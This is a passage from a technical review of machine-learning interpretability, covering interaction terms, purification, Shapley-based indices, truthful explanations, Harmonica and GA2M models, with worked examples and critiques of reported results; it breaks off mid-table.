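| OR | +1 | +1 | −1 if at least one |
| exclusive OR | +½ | +½ | −½ if exactly one |
| functional ANOVA | +¼ if yes, −¼ if no | +¼ if yes, −¼ if no | +¼ if both or neither, −¼ if exactly one |

(The last row also has a constant of ¼.) A reader would conclude from the first row that renting alone is harmless, and from the second that it is as bad as renting and changing jobs together. Both versions make the same predictions, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

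The functional ANOVA follows the convention already used for "never fails" and gives main effects everything they can explain, so the pure interactions of AND and OR are equal in size but opposite in sign. For the loan model (AND), the interaction is +¼ when the two features agree and −¼ when they differ. For a model that gives a point for either feature (OR), it is −¼ when they agree and +¼ when they differ.

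Different logical relationships can therefore produce the same interaction value. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives the example of an AND with one feature missing and an OR with both present. In the first case a feature has no effect because its partner is missing, and in the second because its partner is already enough. Oh instead compares a feature's effect on its own with its effect in context, and labels the result, for example, as "amplified", "redundant", "gated" or "reversed". In the invented example, "never" would be "reversed" because it lowers the score by itself and raises it next to "fails".

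The labels convey information that ordinary scores leave out. SHAP values, for example, are a common measure of feature importance based on Shapley values. On eight real datasets, 45–57% of pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. Oh does not claim to detect interactions more accurately than other methods, and reports that dedicated interaction measures did slightly better on fitted models.

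### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues call their method for reaching the ANOVA form "purification". It treats a surface as a table, with one feature along the rows and the other along the columns. The method subtracts each row's average from that row and adds the average to the first feature's curve. It does the same with the columns and the second feature's curve, and repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. It then moves each curve's average into the constant. Every subtraction has a matching addition, so the predictions stay the same.

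In the AND form of the loan model, the combination table has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The row averages are 0 and ½, and subtracting them leaves (0, 0) and (−½, +½). The column averages are now −¼ and +¼. Subtracting those leaves (+¼, −¼) and (−¼, +¼), which is the last row of the table above. One pass is enough when all combinations are equally common. With unequal frequencies, the method uses weighted averages and may need more passes, but in the reported tests the first pass made almost all of the adjustment.

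Like the masking rates in the previous section, the feature frequencies can change the answer greatly. In the loan model, the average effect of renting equals the probability that an applicant has recently changed jobs, assuming the two are independent. If each feature applies to 10% of applicants, renting adds 0.1 points on average and the pure interaction accounts for 82% of the variance. If each applies to 90%, renting adds 0.9 points and the interaction accounts for 5%. Whether a model is "mostly main effects" therefore depends partly on the data. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) explicitly uses the observed distribution of the features.

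Giles Hooker extended the decomposition to correlated features in 2007. His version imposes the weaker condition described above. Under mild assumptions, exactly one set of terms satisfies this condition and adds up to the function. Ferrere and colleagues give explicit formulas for these terms when the features are continuous and no combination of values is too rare.

Lengerich and colleagues found that purification changed the interpretation of several real models. In a model of Californian house prices, the original surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This side effect of high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco disappeared after purification. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. This happened even though the model was a GA2M,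 whose fitting procedure estimates curves before surfaces to keep main effects out of the surfaces.

The ambiguity has also affected research on algorithms. An earlier study tested whether random forests, which combine many decision trees, could detect interactions between genes. It used five artificial datasets with labels such as "interaction only" and "synergistic", and its results looked discouraging. After purification, the interactions in these two datasets are the same size, but the main effects are three times as large in the "synergistic" one. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests were better at finding interactions between features with strong main effects, which is a more optimistic reading.

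Whether terms interact also depends on the scale of the output, which purification does not settle. The product *X*₁*X*₂ contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log *X*₁ + log *X*₂, contains none. If one condition doubles a risk and another triples it, they interact on the probability scale but not on the log-probability scale. An explanation of a classifier's raw score can therefore have a lower degree than an explanation of the probability computed from it. Readers usually think in probabilities, so the lower-degree formula may be harder for them to use.

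### Interactions that took the credit

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how misleading unpurified interactions can be. In the study, 50 people made a total of 750 choices between two emails, each time picking the one they would rather have an AI system draft. The emails varied in four on/off features: urgency, the effort of writing, the importance of the sender, and whether the email was routine. The researchers then trained models to predict the choices, with and without the six pairwise products of these features.

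In a random forest trained on all ten columns, the products accounted for 61.7% of feature importance, which measures how much the forest relies on each column. But across four types of model, average accuracy was 59.5% with the products and 59.7% without them. Always guessing the more common answer would have given 55.2%.

Lai and colleagues explain that the products repeat information already in the single features. When effort is high, several products that contain effort are likely to be non-zero too, so the forest can use them as substitutes for effort. This agrees with the earlier calculation that single features account for two thirds of the variance of such a product. Six of the ten columns were products, so spreading importance evenly over the columns would have given the products 60% of it.

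This explanation conflicts with an earlier passage in the same paper, where the 61.7% is presented as a sign of real interactions that a conventional statistical test was too weak to detect. The later explanation is more convincing. However, trees can combine single features without product columns, so equal accuracy in a forest does not prove that interactions are absent. Logistic regression is a better test because it can only add up its columns. Adding the products raised its accuracy from 58.0% to 58.7%, or about five more correct choices out of 750. The data are compatible with weak interactions but give no reason to think that interactions drive most of the preferences.

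### Terms made from unreadable features

Even the simplest term is useless to a reader who does not understand the feature in it. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. They had a risk score from a linear model, so every term was of degree one. But the model had more than 400 features, including "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and most of the users' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than from the model or the type of explanation.

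Zytek and colleagues reviewed 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 offered a definition, and only one measured interpretability directly in a user study. They propose several separate properties instead of a single standard. The table lists those that matter most to people who use a model's explanations.

| Property | What the reader can do | Example that has it | Example that lacks it |
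|---|---|---|---|
| readable | recognise the words | age | x12 |
| human-worded | read it as natural language | "the child has no siblings" | "the child has siblings → FALSE" |
| understandable | reason about the quantity | age | log(humidity) |
| meaningful | see why it might affect the outcome | horsepower, for a car's top speed | parents' missing dates of birth, for a child's risk |
| trackable | find the raw data behind it | average heart rate with a link to the recording | a filled-in value that looks like a measurement |
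| simulatable | recalculate it | total miles travelled per year | "test grade over time" |

The properties can conflict with model performance. Models often perform better with rescaled numbers or with categories split into yes/no columns, but both changes make features harder to read. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing such changes before showing an explanation. The right features also depend on the audience. Security analysts, for example, preferred the original network logs to the summary statistics the model used, because they had to investigate specific addresses.

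The taxonomy comes from its authors' experience in five fields, and they do not claim that it is complete. More recent work tries to measure understanding feature by feature. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg and colleagues (2026) use a questionnaire about features such as "credit score". People rate whether they know what the feature measures, understand its units and can tell a high value from a low one. They also rate whether it is fair to use the feature, which is separate from understanding it. Rossberg and colleagues found some measurable changes in explanation quality, and they suggest interviews to find out how specialised terms affect readers.

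Combining features can make an explanation easier or harder to read. A lender who replaces debt and income with their ratio turns an interaction into a single feature that most loan officers know. Zytek and colleagues call such features abstract concepts, and give the example of "participation" in an online course, which combines video watching with homework attempts. Combinations found by a computer may have no familiar name. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network whose prediction is a weighted sum of learned features, and the method translates each feature into a rule. The explanation has degree one if each rule counts as a feature, but the rules contain 2.4 conditions on average. On one dataset, a typical prediction involves 19 rules, so at that average length its explanation has about 46 conditions.

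## What a readable explanation must leave out

Zhang and colleagues begin with a doctor using an AI system to treat a diabetic patient whose tests P, Q and R are all positive. The system recommends 4 units of insulin and explains the dose with weights of 1 each for P and Q and 2 for R. The doctor asks what the dose would be if R were negative. The weights imply 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and explains them with new weights of 1.5 each for P and Q.

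A single formula with weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 would fit both of these doses, but it is harder to fit one formula to all eight combinations of test results. The table completes the example with invented doses. In the formulas, *p* is 1 if test P is positive and 0 if it is negative, and *q* and *r* work the same way.

| Positive tests | Model's dose | *p* + *q* + 2*r* | 0.25 + *p* + *q* + 2*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
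| none | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| R | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| P and Q | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| P and R | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| Q and R | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| all three | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |

Some formulas compute a dose by adding a constant and one weight for each positive test. In any such formula, the doses for R alone and for P and Q together add up to the same total as the doses for no positive tests and for all three, because both totals contain each weight once and the constant twice. The model's doses add up to 6 for the first pair of patients and 4 for the second. Every such formula must therefore differ from the model by at least half a unit for at least one of these four patients.

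### The "impossible trinity"

An explanation method is consistent for a model if it gives the same explaining function for every masked version of an input. An explanation is efficient at an input if its value there equals the model's output. The system in the story is efficient both times, since its weights add up to 4 and then to 3, but it is not consistent. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem when they used SHAP to explain a model's output for a film review. The word "very" had a weight of 15.0%, but removing it lowered the output by only 6.6%.

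Their main theorem states that an explanation method cannot be readable, consistent and efficient at once. The proof starts with a model *f* that is not in the readable class. A consistent method gives one readable function *g* for all masking patterns. If *g* were efficient on every pattern, it would have the same value as *f* everywhere. Then *f* and *g* would be the same function, so *f* would be readable, which is a contradiction.

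The proof uses no facts about neural networks, masking or people. It formalises a point that Rudin and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) had already made in prose, that a perfect explanation could replace the black box. Other impossibility results about explanations are just as modest. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when models rank their features differently by importance, no single ranking can match all of theirs. An appendix compares this with Arrow's theorem about voting systems and calls Arrow's result "much deeper", because there a contradiction arises even when the outcome may depend on the voters.

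The theorem also rules out less than its name suggests. It only shows that a readable and consistent explanation fails on at least one pattern, which need not be the one the reader asked about. Zhang and colleagues summarise this case more broadly, writing that a readable and consistent model cannot be efficient. The formula *p* + *q* + 2*r* is a single readable function, and it gives exactly 4 units for the patient with three positive tests. Using it for all eight patients gives a consistent explanation that is sometimes wrong, while recalculating the weights for each patient gives efficient explanations that are inconsistent with one another.

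The theorem also leaves open how large or common the errors are. Rudin argues that if a tenth of a model's explanations are wrong, people cannot trust any of them, because they don't know which tenth it is. That is a serious objection when people see only the explanation. But a developer who can run the model can check the explanation against it on any masked version that matters, so an error on one pattern in a million need not justify rejecting the explanation.

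*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a "no free lunch" theorem about these errors. It defines the distance between a model and the readable class as the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any readable function can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of inputs, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least this distance. For the insulin doses and formulas of degree one, the distance is half a unit.

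Zhang and colleagues also prove what they call an uncertainty principle. The number of Fourier coefficients in which the explanation and the model differ, multiplied by the share of patterns on which their values differ, is always at least 1. An explanation that gets only one coefficient wrong is therefore wrong on every pattern. For example, the best degree-two explanation of the fraud filter lacked only the triple and missed all eight values by 0.125. The formula *p* + *q* + 2*r* differs from the insulin model in four coefficients, so it must be wrong for at least a quarter of the patients, and it is wrong for exactly two of the eight.

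### The truthful gap

Because no readable explanation can be right everywhere, Zhang and colleagues suggest judging it on the part of the model that it could have expressed. An explanation is truthful if it has the model's own coefficients for every term in C, the list of allowed terms. The truthful gap measures how far it falls short:

truthful gap = Σ (*f̂*(*S*) − *ĝ*(*S*))², summed over the terms *S* in C.

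Here *f̂*(*S*) is the model's coefficient and *ĝ*(*S*) is the explanation's. By Parseval's identity, the rest of the mean squared error is the sum of *f̂*(*S*)² over the terms outside C, which no choice of weights can reduce.

With features coded as +1 and −1, the Fourier expansion of the insulin model is

2.25 + 0.5*x*_P + 0.5*x*_Q + *x*_R + 0.25*x*_P*x*_Q − 0.25*x*_P*x*_R − 0.25*x*_Q*x*_R.

If C contains the constant and the single features, the unreadable part is the sum of the three squared pair coefficients, 3/16, or 0.1875. In this coding, *p* + *q* + 2*r* has the right weight for each test, but its constant is 2 instead of 2.25, so its truthful gap is 0.25², or 0.0625. The two parts add to 0.25, the mean squared error of a formula that is off by one unit for two of eight patients.

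The truthful explanation of degree one is the last column of the table, 0.25 + *p* + *q* + 2*r*. It has the smallest possible mean squared error, 0.1875, but it is wrong for all eight patients and gives 4.25 units for the one the doctor is treating. The formula with a truthful gap is right for six of the eight. Zhang and colleagues write that what a truthful explanation conveys is true, though not the whole truth. That fairly describes its weights, which are correct averages over the patterns, but not its doses.

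### One explanation or many

A designer can reduce the error by dividing the masking patterns into groups and explaining each group separately, but the explanations can then disagree about whether a word is favourable. In the invented scores for "never fails", with *b* again standing for "fails", the score is −*b* when "never" is masked and −1 + 2*b* when "never" is kept. Both formulas are linear and have no error, but "fails" is unfavourable in the first and favourable in the second. The best single linear explanation gives "fails" a weight of +0.5, which is the average of its weights in the two formulas.

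Zhang and colleagues express this trade-off as an inequality. They measure each local explanation's error on its own group and its distance there from the average of all the local explanations. These errors and distances add up to at least the average explanation's total error on the same groups. This follows from the triangle inequality, which says that a detour cannot be shorter than the direct route. In "never fails" the local errors are zero, so the total is all disagreement between the two formulas.

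The inequality compares the local explanations with their own average, which may be a poor explanation, so it does not identify the best compromise. It also does not limit how small the groups can be. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) points out that finding error-free local explanations is trivial when each neighbourhood contains a single point. With six words there would be 64 such explanations, which together would just list the model's outputs.

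A designer can write an interaction as a separate formula for each group of inputs, such as "If 'never' is present, 'fails' adds 2; otherwise it subtracts 1." This is easy to read because the groups are easy to recognise. If the groups had no recognisable description, the reader would have to work out which formula applies.

### Shapley values and their extensions

Shapley values are the best-known way to make an explanation efficient. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

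φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ *i*) − *f*(*S*)],

summed over all sets *S* of the other features. The factorials count orderings. Add the features to a blank input one at a time in a random order, and note how much the output changes when feature *i* arrives. The average change over all orders is the Shapley value.

In the insulin example, test R raises the dose by 3 when it comes first, by 2 when it comes second and by 1 when it comes last. The average is 2, which is R's weight in the doctor's explanation. P and Q each have an average of 1. The doctor asked what happens when R alone is removed from the complete set. The dose falls by 1, the amount R adds when it comes last, so the weight of 2 is correct as an average but does not answer the doctor's question.

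The appeal of Shapley values comes from four axioms, which no other values satisfy together. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, linearity and dummy. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full and blank inputs. Symmetry requires interchangeable features to get equal values. Linearity requires the values for a sum of two models to be the sums of the values for each model. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never changes the output to get zero.

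*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that Shapley values are also the coefficients of a regression. The regression fits a weighted sum of single features to the model's outputs, and the fit must be exact on the full and blank inputs. Every other pattern, with *k* of the *n* features kept, gets a weight proportional to 1 / [C(*n*, *k*) *k* (*n* − *k*)], where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of such patterns. With 20 features, a pattern that keeps one feature counts about 49,000 times as much as a pattern that keeps ten. If all patterns count equally instead, the coefficients are Banzhaf values, which also come from game theory, and the fit is the truthful explanation of degree one. The same procedure can therefore give an efficient or a truthful explanation, depending on how it weights the patterns.

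The four axioms no longer determine a unique answer when pairs and larger groups also receive values. An older extension, the Shapley interaction index, does not satisfy efficiency. In the model *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *c* *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, with features coded as 1 and 0, the index assigns *c*/2 to each of the three pairs, or 1.5*c* in all. Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index satisfies efficiency, so the total is *c*, and adds an axiom about how to distribute large interactions.

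At degree *k*, the Shapley-Taylor index gives every term of fewer than *k* features its conjunction weight from the Möbius transform and divides the remainder among the terms of exactly *k* features. When *k* is two, the value of a single feature is its effect on a blank input, and the index divides all larger interactions among the pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the index on a hundred film-review sentences. In one that ended with "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation was 78% of the total change in the output.

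Tsai and colleagues keep the regression instead. Their index, Faith-Shap, allows terms up to a chosen degree and fits them using the same pattern weights that produce Shapley values. They show that only this choice of weights satisfies all four axioms. The table compares the two indices at degree two on the fraud filter, which outputs 1 only if a payment is large, foreign and made at night.

| Features kept | Filter's output | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Truthful explanation |
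|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| two | 0 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| one | 0 | 0 | −0.167 | −0.125 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| mean squared error | | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.016 |

Shapley-Taylor gives each pair a weight of ⅓ and each single feature 0. Faith-Shap gives each pair ½ and each single feature −⅙, which spreads the error more evenly. Unlike the truthful explanation, both are exact for the payment in question.

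Tsai and colleagues argue that the Shapley-Taylor index gives too much weight to the blank input. Their example is a job for 11 people that requires at least two. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units through friction. One person working alone achieves nothing, so the Shapley-Taylor index gives every individual 0. It then divides the group's output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, giving each +0.1, as if people worked better together. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the example's actual values of 1 and −0.1. Faith-Shap is clearly better here for a reader who wants to know how the team works, although the Shapley-Taylor values for individuals are correct for what one person achieves alone.

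### Harmonica

Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm called Harmonica to look for truthful explanations. It comes from *Hyperparameter Optimization* (2017), where its purpose was to choose settings for training a model. The algorithm tried random combinations of on/off settings, fitted a short polynomial to the results, and looked for the combination that minimised the polynomial. For explanations, only the fitting step matters:

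1. Choose *T* masking patterns at random, with every pattern equally likely, and run the model on each.
2. Find the weights α on the terms in C that minimise the sum of squared errors plus λ Σ|α(*S*)|.
3. Use the weighted sum of those terms as the explanation.

With the penalty λ, the algorithm can estimate more weights than there are observations, provided most of the weights are close to zero. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 masked versions, but a 50-word sentence has 20,876 terms up to degree three, counting the constant. The penalty also introduces an error. Given every pattern, the algorithm would move each coefficient towards zero by λ/2*T* and set the smallest to exactly zero. A penalised explanation is therefore shorter than the truthful one but has a small truthful gap.

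Apart from its choice of terms, Harmonica is close to LIME. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes LIME's objective, which also adds a complexity penalty to a measure of infidelity. Harmonica, however, counts all patterns equally and measures complexity by the sum of the absolute weights. Without the penalty, and if C contains all terms up to some degree, Harmonica's target is the function that Tsai and colleagues call the Faith-Banzhaf index. They write it using conjunction terms and credit earlier work for the formula.

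Harmonica is guaranteed to reach a mean squared error of ε with a number of masked versions that grows roughly as (*s*²/ε) log |C|, where *s* is the sum of the absolute values of all the model's coefficients and |C| is the number of allowed terms. The guarantee holds only if the terms outside C account for a mean square of at most ε/4, so it covers only models that are almost readable to begin with. *Lecture Notes* (2019) makes a similar assumption for training settings, that the function has low degree and few large coefficients. Zhang and colleagues reply that if a model violates the assumption, no method can explain it in a consistent and meaningful way. That may be true for a fixed list of terms, but a different list, or a search for a few terms of any degree, might still work.

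Their simpler alternative, the low-degree algorithm, estimates each coefficient separately by multiplying the model's output by the corresponding term and averaging over random patterns. In a test on film-review sentences, it had a larger error than Harmonica even with five times as many samples.

Two variants give up some consistency to reduce the error. Harmonica-anchor picks *k* random masking patterns as anchors, assigns each sampled pattern to the nearest anchor, and fits a separate explanation to each group. The constrained version adds a penalty for differences between the explanations and their average. With five anchors on film-review sentences, the error on inputs with at most one word masked was 0.022 without this penalty and 0.030 with the strongest penalty reported. A single explanation of the same degree had an error of 0.054. The penalty therefore brought some agreement between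 the local explanations with little loss of accuracy. But because the anchors are random, the groups have no description a reader could use.

### Recovering known polynomials

Zhang and colleagues checked the methods on polynomials with known coefficients. The one of degree two was

½*x*₁ − ⅓*x*₂ + ¼*x*₃ − ⅕*x*₁*x*₂ + ⅙*x*₁*x*₃ − ⅐*x*₂*x*₃,

and the one of degree three had an additional ⅛*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The methods that can use interactions were allowed terms up to the polynomial's own degree.

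| Method | Degree two | Degree three |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | not recovered | not recovered |
| SHAP | not recovered | not recovered |
| Shapley interaction index | not recovered | not recovered |
| Shapley-Taylor | recovered | reported as not recovered |
| Faith-Shap | recovered | recovered |
| low-degree algorithm | recovered | recovered |
| Harmonica | recovered | recovered |

The result for Shapley-Taylor at degree three is almost certainly a mistake. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that, when the highest allowed degree is *k*, their index gives any conjunction of *k* or fewer features a weight of 1 on that conjunction and 0 on all other terms. By linearity, the index is exact for every model of degree *k* or lower, including this polynomial. Zhang and colleagues were also unsure whether Faith-Shap can recover higher-degree coefficients in theory. It can, because the formula in *Faith-Shap*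 starts from the conjunction weights and corrects them only for terms above the allowed degree, and this polynomial has none.

The success of several methods is unsurprising, because a regression can reach zero error when the model itself is readable, and it then finds the same function however it weights the patterns. The weights matter only when the model contains terms outside C. LIME failed only because it could not express terms beyond single features. Its outputs for both polynomials equal ½*x*₁ − ⅓*x*₂ + ¼*x*₃ on every pattern, so it recovered all the single-feature coefficients correctly. By the definition of the truthful gap, that is a perfect score for a list of single features.

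### Tests on film reviews and photographs

The larger experiments used models whose coefficients nobody knew in advance. One used a small neural network that classifies IMDb film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, with whole sentences as features. Another used ResNet-101, an image classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 16 patches. The radius of a test is the largest number of features masked at once, so a test at radius 1 covers the original input and the versions with one feature missing. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error, so lower is better.

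| Method | Highest degree | IMDb, radius 1 | IMDb, all patterns | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.062 | 0.089 | 0.242 | 0.326 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.085 | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.312 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0.123 | 0.207 | 0.232 | 0.511 |
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 0.118 | 0.232 | 1.368 | 3.214 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0.044 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.227 |
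| Faith-Shap | 2 | 0.040 | 0.074 | 0.124 | 0.210 |
| Harmonica | 2 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 0.129 | 0.169 |
| Harmonica | 3 | 0.018 | 0.048 | 0.105 | 0.157 |

(Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one, and Integrated Hessians does the same for pairs.)

Comparisons between methods of the same degree are the most informative, because a method without pairs cannot capture what pairs contribute. Over all patterns, degree-two Harmonica had about 30% lower error than Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap on the reviews, and about 19% lower error than Faith-Shap on the photographs. Raising Harmonica's degree from two to three reduced its error by a further 7% on both.

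Zhang and colleagues report a much larger headline figure, an error 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients for Harmonica-anchor with nine anchors on ImageNet at radius 1. But their own numbers give a factor of 5.4, since the errors were 0.0430 for Harmonica-anchor and 0.2322 for Integrated Gradients. The factor of 31.8 comes from the comparison with Integrated Hessians, whose error was 1.3681. If the explained output is a probability, Integrated Hessians did worse than always answering 0.5, which requires no explanation and is never wrong by more than 0.5. SHAP had the lowest error of the rival methods in that test, 2.8 times that of Harmonica-anchor. Harmonica-anchor's nine explanations also have 137 weights each, or 1,233 in total, compared with 17 for SHAP.

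The speed comparison also needs care, because Harmonica ran the masked versions in parallel while LIME and SHAP ran them one after another. With 2,000 samples on film-review sentences, Harmonica took 225 seconds at degree two and 616 at degree three, while LIME took 1,499 and SHAP 1,235.

### Whether the test favours Harmonica

Harmonica chooses its weights to minimise the squared error over random masking patterns, and the test over all patterns measures almost the same error. With enough samples and no penalty, Harmonica would have the lowest squared error of any explanation with the same terms, whatever the model. Its wins over all patterns therefore show that it found nearly the right weights from a limited sample, but not that those weights make a better explanation. Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor index come from axioms that do not require a good fit on every pattern. Zhang and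 colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley-Taylor index was not meant for consistent explanations, and they had to extend it to masked inputs themselves.

Tests near the original input are more independent of the method, since Harmonica's random patterns mask about half of the features. At radius 1 on the reviews, Harmonica of degree two was off by 0.1 or more on 0.4% of the versions, compared with 3.4% for Faith-Shap and 23% for SHAP.

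On the photographs, by contrast, SHAP was more accurate than Harmonica at radius 1. It was off by that much on 29% of the versions, compared with 32% for Harmonica of degree three and 42% for Harmonica of degree two. SHAP also had the lowest squared error at radius 1 for two other image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG16, even though it uses only single features. SHAP is exact on the unmasked photograph by design, which helps when the test includes few other versions. Someone who wants to know what one missing patch would change has no strong reason to prefer Harmonica for photographs.

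Zhang and colleagues also compared truthful gaps, using the terms up to degree three as the list C. On ImageNet, they reported gaps of 0.246 for Harmonica of degree three, 0.430 for Faith-Shap, 0.474 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.660 for Harmonica of degree two. Going by these figures, only the version of Harmonica with triples beat the rival methods, and it had an advantage because the others cannot express the triples on the list.

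However, these numbers cannot be truthful gaps. The gap is one part of the mean squared error, so it can't be larger than that error. For Harmonica of degree two, the squared error over all patterns was about 0.169², or 0.029, far below the reported 0.660. The mistake is in the appendix's formula, which adds up the coefficient errors and then squares the total, when it should square each error first. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 on two terms would therefore count as no gap, and errors with the same sign would count too much.

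With the correct formula, the four explanations would have the same unreadable part, since none uses terms above degree three, and their truthful gaps would differ only by their mean squared errors. Based on the errors in the table, Harmonica of degree two should have a smaller gap than Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, about 0.015 smaller in the case of Faith-Shap. The truthful gap would rank the methods in the same order as the squared error over all patterns, so it would add no independent evidence.

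*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* lists four other measures of fidelity from an earlier review: region perturbation, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimation and infidelity. A comparison that used several measures would be less likely to favor a method because it optimizes one of them.

How the patches were masked affected the errors more than the choice of method did. When Zhang and colleagues replaced masked patches with the average pixel value, Harmonica of degree three had an error of 0.116 over all patterns. When they blurred the patches instead, even LIME had an error of only 0.039. Blurring leaves part of the picture visible, so the model's output probably changes less and there is less to explain. The paper gives absolute errors rather than the share of variance explained, so a low error can mean either that the explanation is good or that the masking barely affected the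 model.

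## How much accuracy pairwise and third-order terms add

When a model is built from readable terms, limiting those terms reduces its accuracy on real outcomes rather than its fidelity to another model. Researchers can measure the loss by training models of different degrees on the same data and comparing their errors. Most of the evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, where Weld and Bansal already expected readable models to do well.

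### Curves first, then surfaces

A GA2M has the form

*g*(*y*) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ),

where *y* is the expected outcome and the second sum covers a selected set of pairs. A GAM leaves out the second sum. The function *g* sets the scale on which the terms add up. For a price, that is usually the price itself. For a yes/no outcome it is usually the log-odds, which the model converts into a probability at the end.

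Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) are GAMs or GA2Ms made from many small decision trees. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) sets out how this kind of fitting works for curves:

1. Start with every curve at zero.
2. Take one feature and calculate the model's current error on each row of the data.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts those errors from that feature alone, and add a fraction of its output to the feature's curve.
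4. Do the same for the next feature, and go round all the features many times.

A tree with one feature is a step function, so the finished curves have steps. After fitting the curves, the method ranks pairs of features by how much a surface for each pair would reduce the remaining error, and keeps as many of the top pairs as the user chooses. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) notes that FAST, a measure for choosing the pairs, was introduced with GA2Ms.

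In a GAM, the curve for age shows the model's entire use of age. Van Ness and Udell (2025), in *dnamite*, point out that this is no longer true once age also appears in a pairwise surface. Freezing the curves before fitting the surfaces, or purifying the result, makes the curve for age well defined, but the reader still has to look at every surface that contains age to see its full effect.

### The argument for stopping at pairs

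Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues introduced the GA2M, which stops at pairwise terms, in 2013. The usual argument for stopping at pairs is that people can see them in a plot. A line plot shows a function of one feature, and a heat map uses colour to show the output of a function of two. A function of three features would need a stack of heat maps, one for each value of the third feature. In *Data-Efficient and Interpretable Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Chang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) add that the line plots and heat maps involve no approximation, so they are always faithful to the model.

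The best-known example is a GA2M that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015, which predicts a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Weld and Bansal describe three of its 56 components. The curve for age is low and flat for young patients, rises quickly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. The term for asthma lowers the predicted risk, the opposite of what a doctor would expect. Caruana and colleagues concluded that asthma patients in the data had probably received fast and aggressive treatment. The model was accurate on the test data but would have badly underestimated the risk for an asthma patient who had not received that treatment. Because the mistake was visible, a doctor could correct it by setting the term to zero.

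The third component is a heat map of age and cancer. Among cancer patients, younger ones have a higher predicted risk, perhaps because those who develop cancer young are critically ill.

This example is better evidence for curves than for surfaces. The asthma term and the curve for age both have degree one, so a plain GAM could have led to the same discoveries. In a GA2M, setting the asthma term to zero removes the effect of asthma only if no surface includes asthma.

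A heat map can also show patterns where the model had no data to learn from. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the data points on top of their surfaces and found large areas without any. In a model of footballers, the surface for release clause and height has pronounced bumps where there are no players. A reader who sees only the colours cannot tell which areas have no data. Curves can have the same problem, but it is more common with surfaces because data spread more thinly over two dimensions than over one.

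### Cheap polynomials

Every extra degree multiplies the number of possible terms, and for years this made high-degree models impractical on wide tables. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, found a way around it with a model called SPAM. An ordinary polynomial of degree two has a separate weight for each pair of features. SPAM instead learns lists of numbers, one number per feature, and squares the weighted sums they define. For example, the list (1, 2, 3) gives

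(*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃)²,

which contains the pairs *x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁*x*₃ and *x*₂*x*₃ with weights of 4, 6 and 12. A single list ties the weights of all the pairs together, so the model adds up several squares, each with its own list and multiplier. The number of lists is the rank. For triples, the model cubes the sums instead of squaring them. With *d* features, each degree therefore costs about rank times *d* numbers, while a full polynomial of degree *k* needs on the order of *d*^*k*.

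The reduction is very large for datasets with many features. One of the datasets, a collection of newsgroup posts, has 146,016 features and therefore about 10.7 billion pairs, but a hundred lists would require only 14.6 million numbers. Adding triples would require another 14.6 million, although there are more than 500 trillion of them.

The neural version of SPAM uses a small network to learn a curve for each feature, then multiplies the curves. Dubey and colleagues compared it with a neural additive model, a GAM made from the same networks. The table gives their results by degree. Higher is better except for California Housing, where lower is better.

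| Dataset and measure | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Deep network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
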